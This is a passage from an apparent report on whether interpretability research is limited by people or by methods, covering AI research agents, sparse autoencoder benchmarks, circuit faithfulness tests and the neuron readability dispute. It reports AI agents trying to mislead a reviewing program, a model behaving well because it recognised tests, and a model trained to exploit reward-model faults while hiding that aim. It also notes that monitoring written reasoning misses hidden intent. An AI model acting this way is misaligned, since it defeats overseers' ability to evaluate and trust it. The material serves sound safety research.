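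The agents nearly matched human experts on the first of these, with a top score of 92.9 out of 100 against the experts' 98.9. The best agent scored 31.5 on pushing the model towards the concept, while the experts' features scored 57.8. Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements.

The second gap may exaggerate the agents' weakness. While searching, they could measure when a feature was active but had no tool to test its effect on the model's writing. Some of the experts' features came from a public list of features that people use to steer the model, so someone had probably picked them because they work. Agents built on generally more capable models also tended to rank higher, so agents built on later models will probably do better.

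According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, current interpretability tools have not clearly improved what these agents can do, though better tools might be expected to help them as they are supposed to help people. The survey gives the example of activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

### Who would judge the agents' work

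If agents can run experiments but cannot reliably judge them, the shortage becomes one of people who can judge them. In the imaginary field with 20 researchers and two supervisors, agents would raise the number of projects workers could carry out each year from 40 to thousands, but the field would still finish only 20. It could finish more only if each project took less of a supervisor's time, or if something other than a supervisor checked the results.

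Checking can take a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues limited themselves to two papers because each review took someone who knew the question well days of work. Chen and colleagues could handle 1,601 methods because a program scored each one, and they note that no person could have inspected that many by rerunning them.

Employers already see something similar among programmers. They told MATS Research that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because seniors notice when the code is badly designed. Juniors often accept what the tool produces, and someone has to rewrite it later.

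Reviewing an agent's work may also be harder than reviewing a student's. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training an AI system on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. An agent can also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

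Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect people in a highly automated field to act much like a funding body, judging results and deciding where resources go. Yudkowsky began his case for prizes by claiming that funders do this badly in most alignment research. If he is right, automation would make the field depend more on judgments it makes badly, except in areas where results are easy to check.

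Their argument is mostly a prediction about more capable systems, and the evidence so far is milder. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases. Most of it was resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Another AI system caught these eight by reading the agents' written reasoning, which would not work on an agent that kept its intent to mislead out of that reasoning.

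AI systems might take over the judging too. In the study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges agreed well with human judges about whether an explanation was right, but they were given the correct answer. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used for the agents' own checks never recommended acceptance, which matched the experts' verdict. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether those reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

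Automation could make the shortage of supervisors worse. Organisations told MATS Research that within two to five years they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good research judgement. But juniors have usually acquired that judgement by doing the technical work. If AI agents took over so much of this work that each supervisor in the earlier example trained one person instead of three, the number of supervisors would grow by about 14 per cent a year instead of 38 per cent.

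## The case that better methods must come before more people

Some researchers think that adding recruits or supervisors would help interpretability little at present, because the methods they would use don't work well enough. Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from across the field, wrote in January 2025 that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements. If hardly any projects produce findings that hold up when checked, doubling the number of projects will mostly add papers whose findings are unreliable.

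The main evidence comes from tests that compare a sophisticated method with a baseline, a simpler method it must beat to be worth using. Sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular tool, did badly in two such tests in early 2025.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team could not check the features it found against a right answer. Instead, it tested whether those features helped with a practical task, detecting when a user wants a chatbot's help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the result in March 2025.

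They ran harmful and harmless requests through Gemma 2 9B, a chat model that anyone can download. To some harmful requests they added a jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless requests only looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous sentence contained. The detectors learned from 4,046 examples. The hardest test used 3,850 others with unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises, so a detector that had learned only the quirks of its training examples would fail.

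The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The other detectors did the same with only one or a few sparse autoencoder features. The team expected these to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

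Sparse autoencoders had little chance of beating a baseline that scored 0.999. They had also helped the probe by exposing a flaw in the data. Early on, a feature for question marks separated the two sets of requests suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before making the comparison, since otherwise the probe might have learned to detect punctuation. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could expose faults of this kind about as well.

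Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They did not think their own result was enough to justify this, and were more worried by how rarely anyone had found a realistic task on which sparse autoencoders clearly beat simpler methods. They speculated that the field was "over-invested" in this research, though they still expected sparse autoencoders to help people investigate puzzling behaviour.

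### Steering a model towards a concept

The other test, from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), involved changing what a model writes. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing the concept into its answer.

A second language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), so an answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, as it is for a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the instruction.

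The simplest method was to prompt the model to bring up the concept. Another, called difference-in-means, takes the average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes. With a sparse autoencoder, the researchers added the pattern for the feature whose label matched the concept. They also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the DeepMind test. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

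| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

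Prompting scored more than five times as high as sparse autoencoders at steering. The detection scores are less damaging to sparse autoencoders, because they nearly caught up once the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature. Detection was also an easy test, since counting words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model.

Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. The labels came from an automatic system that tends to pick up particular words and miss abstract ideas, so some features were probably mislabelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and relabel the features, and report that sparse autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA. That is a large improvement, though LoRA scored well below prompting in the original test. Part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, however, was that they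 could find concepts without such examples.

### The argument that the whole approach is wrong

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the problem is more fundamental than the flaws of any one tool. A large neural network, they argue, is a complex system, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking individual molecules, and they see no more reason to explain a chatbot by tracking individual neurons.

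They also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to cover fully. The parameters of such a model fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller one. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

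Their last argument is the field's poor record. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did less well when the question format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want fewer resources for the field. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. Hendrycks has a stake in the comparison because he has worked on representation engineering.

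The strongest reply is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Neel Nanda of DeepMind conceded to Wiblin in July 2025 that the most ambitious version of interpretability, which he had once hoped for, was probably dead. But he compared the field to biology, where people have learned an enormous amount despite finding few elegant laws. The argument from size applies to explaining a whole model, but a developer may need the answer to only one question.

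When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, it found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Nanda's team sets out its current approach, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model took the tests again. It then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

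This happened after Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, and it is good evidence that looking inside a model can be useful. It is weaker evidence for tracing circuits, because subtracting one broad pattern of activity is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda's team also points out that the subtracted pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal, though the team doubts this happened.

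The decade of failure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a handful of people worked in the field for much of that time. Saliency maps, one of the methods on the list, show which parts of an input affected a decision and aren't meant to explain the computation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, answers sceptics with cases where interpretability led to better AI systems, including a 2013 image classifier that set a new standard. Those cases show that the research can be useful to engineers, but not that it makes models safer.

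The point about unusual cases is harder to answer because a model could hide deception in whatever part nobody understands. Nanda responds that developers should never rely on interpretability alone.

### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

By the end of 2025, researchers who agreed that the methods were inadequate had split over how to improve them. The split became public at the NeurIPS conference that December. Particle.news' *NeurIPS 2025 Ends With Record Attendance, Deep Split on Interpretability* reported that Google's team had announced a turn towards practical work, while OpenAI's lead had called for deeper reverse-engineering.

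Nanda's team starts from a safety goal, such as stopping models from realising they are being tested. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should improve as the research gets closer to the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompts and probes, and develop a new one only if those fail. They may also explore freely, but they aim to check after two weeks whether anything they found helps with a real task.

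The team drew this lesson from its own work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. He learned more when the team began asking what the autoencoders could do. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

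Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal view. He compares quick fixes to changing a program's settings at random until it works. Nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working, because nobody knows why it worked. Gao thinks methods people understand are more likely to carry over to future AI systems, which may be very different from today's.

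His evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out another large part of the network. Gao's team instead trains new networks in which most of the parameters are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. The team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

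Those networks are easier to understand because the team built them that way, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. He takes this to mean there is plenty of measurable progress to make, but a sceptic could cite the same score as a reason not to hire anyone yet.

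One reader of Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent, arguing that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The reader asked how Gao's programme differed from the pragmatic one if he would settle for less than certainty.

The pragmatic programme has critics too. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that people who choose research by its expected use will miss such discoveries. In the post, the team accepts that this might be true and says it is divided over how much undirected research to do. It argues only that interpretability already has plenty of people following their curiosity, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical.

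A 2026 post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods require the extra work of looking inside a model and then have to compete with methods that don't. Only work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. This is a serious problem if the baseline works only on today's models. Nanda's team gives its own example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a more careful model.

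During 2026 Anthropic turned towards near-term safety work, which brought its interpretability team closer to DeepMind's position. Work on small networks also continued. In January the post *AlgZoo* presented networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still unexplained. By June researchers had held a workshop on what statistical physics could offer the ambitious programme. Gao's proposed milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model with about 117 million parameters.

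### What each programme would do with ten more researchers

Nanda's programme would probably divide ten new researchers among several safety problems. One group might look for better ways to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. Another might work out whether a model that had put a security flaw in code was scheming or confused. Beginners would start with a provisional task, because the team thinks free exploration takes more judgement than most newcomers have.

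This would ease the shortage of supervisors a little. Newcomers could use a task's score to judge whether an idea had worked, much as Anthropic's automated researchers did. Someone experienced would still have to choose the task and notice when a high score was no longer meaningful.

Gao's programme would need the ten people to stay with one problem for longer. Some could design stricter tests of whether a circuit explains a behaviour, and others could train sparse networks that do better on those tests. A few might try to connect a sparse network to part of an ordinary one to help explain how the ordinary one works. Gao expects researchers to learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2, so the benefits might take years.

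Hendrycks and Hiscott would send all ten elsewhere. Nanda partly agrees. He told Wiblin that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, although it still needed people. Both programmes would take more researchers, but not to keep refining the methods that performed worse than the baselines.

### Whether more people have produced better methods

If methods are the bottleneck, adding people should produce more papers that use the same tools and little improvement on tasks that matter, whereas if people are the bottleneck, a larger field should also produce better tools. The field's rapid growth since about 2020 already provides some evidence about which is true.

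Much of the evidence favours the methods-first view. Researchers designed several new kinds of sparse autoencoder that reconstructed activations more accurately, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction accuracy may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. DeepMind's team spent months on the same kind of improvement. A linear probe did best in the harmful-request test and a subtraction did best against Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, and neither method needed hundreds of specialists.

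There are also signs that extra people help when they have something definite to improve. Wu and colleagues introduced their benchmark in the same paper as ReFT-r1, which steered more than twice as well as difference-in-means. About 16 months later Jørgensen and Hansen, a team of two, used that benchmark to show that sparse autoencoders could steer far better than the benchmark's first results had suggested. Gao's simpler circuits are also a new method, though nobody has yet shown that they help with a safety task.

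A fair test would be to choose a fixed set of a few tasks now and record each year how far the best interpretability method beats the best simple one, along with the number of people in the field. The models would also have to stay the same, because Nanda attributes some recent successes to more capable models, which make new experiments possible. If the lead grew as people joined, the case for recruiting would be strong. If the number of papers tripled and the lead stayed near zero, it would be better to pay a few people to find new methods than to train many more in the old ones.

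## How an interpretability finding is checked, and how the checks fail

Yudkowsky's case for prizes assumes that people can tell when somebody has made a discovery about a network. Interpretability researchers check claimed discoveries in several ways, some much stronger than others. They can look at examples and judge whether the claim seems plausible, or change the network and see whether its output changes as the claim predicts. In the strictest checks, someone plants a known answer in a network and other people try to find it. A wrong or incomplete explanation can pass any of these checks.

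### Plausible examples

Researchers often label a neuron or feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common, as Transluce did for the 9.11 demonstration. This method is good for forming hypotheses but poor for testing them, because people can find something in common among almost any ten texts.

Networks with random parameters are a useful control because they are untrained and so cannot contain learned concepts. Sparse autoencoders trained on their activations still produce features that seem meaningful, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these from the features of a trained network. One possible reason is that the patterns come from the text itself. Similar passages produce similar activations even in a random network, so an autoencoder can group them even though the network has learned nothing. Some features of trained networks clearly do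 reflect learned computation, but a high score alone isn't enough to identify them.

The texts that activate a neuron can also mislead researchers about what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from the 9.11 demonstration. The neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" when a prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Choi and colleagues' method labelled the neuron automatically from the texts that activate it, and the label doesn't mention John.

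### Interventions and the GPT-2 circuit

An intervention tests whether the network uses what a researcher has found. The best-known finding tested this way is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and studied how it predicted the next word. The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

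The researchers scored the model by its logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next word before it turns those numbers into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to giving Mary about 35 times the probability of John. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

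To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced part of its computation with activations from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the score fell sharply, the replaced part had carried information about the answer. They started with heads that affected the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that those depended on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads and does roughly three things:

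1. Some heads notice that John has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from John.
3. A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once, and the score fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads had done much less of it while the name movers were working. Someone who ran only this intervention might wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

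Removing a part can therefore understate its importance, or overstate it, because a network may fail when its activations become unlike those that occurred in training. The researchers found that setting a head's output to zero gave erratic results, so they replaced it with the head's average output on similar sentences with random names.

### Faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score measures how far a proposed explanation reproduces what the network does. For a circuit, researchers remove everything else and see how well the circuit performs alone. The usual normalised version is:

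faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything removed) / (score of full model − score with everything removed)

Suppose a model picks the right name 99 per cent of the time, its circuit alone does so 90 per cent of the time, and with everything removed the model guesses and is right 50 per cent of the time. The circuit's faithfulness is (90 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.82. Subtracting the 50 per cent baseline ensures that a circuit that only guesses scores zero. Without the subtraction, that circuit would score 0.51 and the one in this example would score 0.91.

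Wang and colleagues divided their circuit's score of 3.10 by the full model's 3.56, which means the circuit kept 87 per cent of the score. The two measures should be close in this case, because a model with no information about the names should have an average logit difference near zero.

A high score doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away, but the simpler circuit explained less of what the model does. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer can raise faithfulness above 1.

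The researchers therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two scores stayed close. If a circuit lacks the backup heads, removing its name movers should sharply lower its score but not the full model's. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, far too many to try, so they also searched for sets that would make the scores differ widely, building each set one head at a time. For the worst set they found, the scores differed by 3.09, almost as much as the circuit's full score. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search.

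The minimality test checked for unnecessary heads. For each head, it searched for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With those other heads removed, every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the full model's score. This shows that no head was idle, but 1 per cent is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ignoring the name that appears twice, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passage, the model ranked John above Mary 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the general account, because the prediction could easily have failed and the John sentence rules out extra length as the cause. It is weaker evidence about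 the individual heads, and they admit that someone could have found the same trick without the circuit.

The paper was unusually careful but left a lot unexplained. The researchers focused on attention heads and did not work out what the model's neurons contributed, although the model could not do the task when they removed the neurons in every layer after the first. They also lacked time for some of the checks they wanted to run on the heads that detect repeated names.

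### Different tests and different explanations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor choices about how to remove parts of a model can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. These choices include whether to replace a head's output with zero, an average, or its output on another sentence, and whether to remove whole heads or only the connections between them.

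These choices change what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical layout, so the averages that replaced the removed heads still carried information about that layout. If they had averaged over unrelated sentences, the circuit would also have had to work out where the names were. Two researchers can correctly report different faithfulness scores for the same circuit, so a score of 0.87 means little unless the researcher also says what replaced the missing parts.

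Even if researchers agreed on how to remove parts of a network, several explanations could still pass the same test. Suppose a network should output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check for "first on, second off" and "second on, first off", and output "yes" for either. Both methods always give the same outputs, so researchers can't tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses.

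Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that looking inside a network often doesn't settle the matter. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks on logical tasks like this one, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Different circuits in one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could also match the network's activations under the tests researchers normally use.

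Larger networks have far more possible circuits, and nobody can list them all, so rival explanations could easily go unnoticed. But an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it might be enough for an explanation to predict a network's behavior and let people control it. That would suit an engineer who wants to fix the 9.11 mistake, but it would reassure someone checking for deception less, because two explanations that agree on every test might disagree about untested situations.

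### Networks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a network whose workings they already know. Khan and colleagues, for example, tested agents on 84 small networks made from short programs. A method that gives the wrong explanation of such a network fails the test, even if its examples are plausible and its faithfulness is high.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark, *MIB*, which covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, mostly by how faithful their circuits are at different sizes. Other researchers had trained one of the models to contain a particular circuit, so for that model the methods' circuits can also be compared with the true one. The other part tests whether a method can locate in the activations a quantity that a sensible solution would use, such as the digit to carry in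 an addition. A method that learned from labelled examples did best on that part, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows how a method can reproduce a network's output without recovering its parts. Its testbed is a language model whose neurons are clear enough to serve as an answer key. One method tested was a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. With eight features active at a time, the transcoder's error was about 0.9 per cent. But on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its features scored 0.56 for what activates the real neurons and 0.71 for what those neurons write to the output. The sparse autoencoder had a larger error, 3.6 per cent, and scored lower on both measures.

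Networks with known answers are artificially easy to understand, so a method that works on them may fail on ordinary networks. Testing on ordinary networks brings back the problem Haklay and colleagues found, that language models may have memorized published answer keys. GPT-5 could describe the GPT-2 name circuit, including the layers and numbers of particular heads, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

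### Blind audits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the blind audit that Amodei described, in which teams looked for a flaw that another team had put in a model. Researchers at Anthropic gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when those programs reward the wrong things.

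First they trained the model on invented documents about the faults of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit such faults without admitting it. The model would then put chocolate in recipes where nobody would want it. It also exploited some faults that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

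Four teams tried to discover the aim, knowing only that something might be wrong. Three could inspect the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. They used sparse autoencoder features, prompts designed to make the model reveal the aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the auditors didn't know the answer and so could not adjust their methods to fit it. In this case, access to the model and its data revealed something that conversation alone did not. The result doesn't isolate what interpretability added, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained the documents that had given the model its aim. Outside researchers can download the parameters of many models but rarely get the full training data.

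The audit also involved only one model. Auditors who know that a model may be flawed have reason to keep searching until they find something. Including some models with nothing planted in them would show how often auditors raise false alarms. An aim that researchers add through brief training may also be easier to find than one that develops over a model's whole training.

Later work suggests a way to search without the training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took models that researchers had retrained to have hidden behaviours and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Comparing the neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours. This method requires a copy of the model from before the change, which an auditor would not have if the problem had been there from the start.

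### The dispute over readable neurons

A claim from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge an important finding in this field. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts.

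In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading, which he had helped to create. In 2020 he and other researchers presented a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing one neuron.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

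Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a separate "neuron pole". In what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand about 2 to 4 per cent. He thinks the jobs that look unrelated usually grew out of each other during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later responded to "diy" as well, and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

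Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, thought the day the essay was published might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Ball was more careful in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he warned that Cammarata might well be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what they mean. Another observer quoted by thezvi complained that people outside interpretability were treating the essay as the second coming, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were calling it fine.

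*Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK) reports that Neel Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting but objected that it defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

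Nanda's complaint about definitions matters because the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and steam engines. Those could count as one subject or several, depending on how strictly a reader defines a subject. Cammarata agrees that such choices change the number, and says he kept it in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without a figure.

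The same difficulty affects his comparison with earlier work. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. He has now re-examined that model with modern AI tools and judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is normally about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference, but a more lenient standard might explain part of it. thezvi also points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, since they also concern different models.

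Cammarata's best examples are ones where he could have been wrong. He found a neuron in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they contained words with "pr". This is better evidence than the V shape, because he could not have chosen his description to fit words he hadn't yet read. But a few striking cases don't show how often such explanations succeed.

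Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published more systematic tests on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and then tested whether the descriptions could predict what the neurons did. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. It would be harder to tell a passage about the Titanic from one about another ship.

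Tigges and colleagues used a more demanding test that resembles the faithfulness formula. They removed a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced it with activations that another model had estimated from the neuron's description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that they considered recoverable. The result supports the claim that short descriptions capture much of what neurons do, but only when the neurons are strongly active. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

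These tests are much stronger evidence than plausible examples, but they used a different model, so they don't confirm the 90 per cent figure. Tigges and colleagues say only that a majority of that model's neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others. Cammarata is also one of the paper's five authors, all of whom work for a company that sells interpretability.

Independent evidence supports part of his case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that circuits built from neurons can be about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. For a typical such feature, the neuron's activity almost perfectly predicted when the feature would be active, with a score of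 at least 0.977, where guessing gives 0.5. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

So researchers may have been too quick to abandon neurons. But understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand a network. In an example from Nanda, reported in Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A person could describe both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

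The number of neurons at work makes this worry more serious. Tigges and colleagues had found that they could switch off the weakest 92 per cent of the activations they examined and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number kept for each token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so anyone who wants to explain a single word of its output has more neurons to consider.

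That post challenges the claim that few neurons matter at a time, not the claim that each has one job. By the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai had promised a separate test of the 90 per cent figure but had not published it. A convincing test would define "one job" before anyone looked at the neurons and use judges with no stake in the answer. It would also mix in random combinations of neurons without telling the judges which were which. If the judges found one job for most of those too, the figure would reflect people's skill at finding patterns more than it reflected anything about neural networks.

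## How this compares with checking results in other sciences

In the autumn of 2026, interpretability researchers disagreed about whether most neurons serve a single function, even though any of them could download the model and examine its neurons. Researchers in some sciences can settle such disputes in an afternoon, while in others it takes decades. The difference depends on what they check a claim against, how much effort the check takes compared with the discovery, who can do it, and how often false claims pass.

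| Field | What people check a claim against | Cost of the check | Who can do it | How often false claims pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, proof written for a computer | Fixed rules of logic | Small once the proof is in that form | Anyone with a computer | Almost never, if the computer's version says what the author claims |
| Mathematics, proof written for people | Experts' understanding | Days to years of expert time | A few specialists | Sometimes; nobody knows the rate |
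| Particle physics | New data and an agreed threshold | About as much as the discovery | Large teams with a detector | Rarely |
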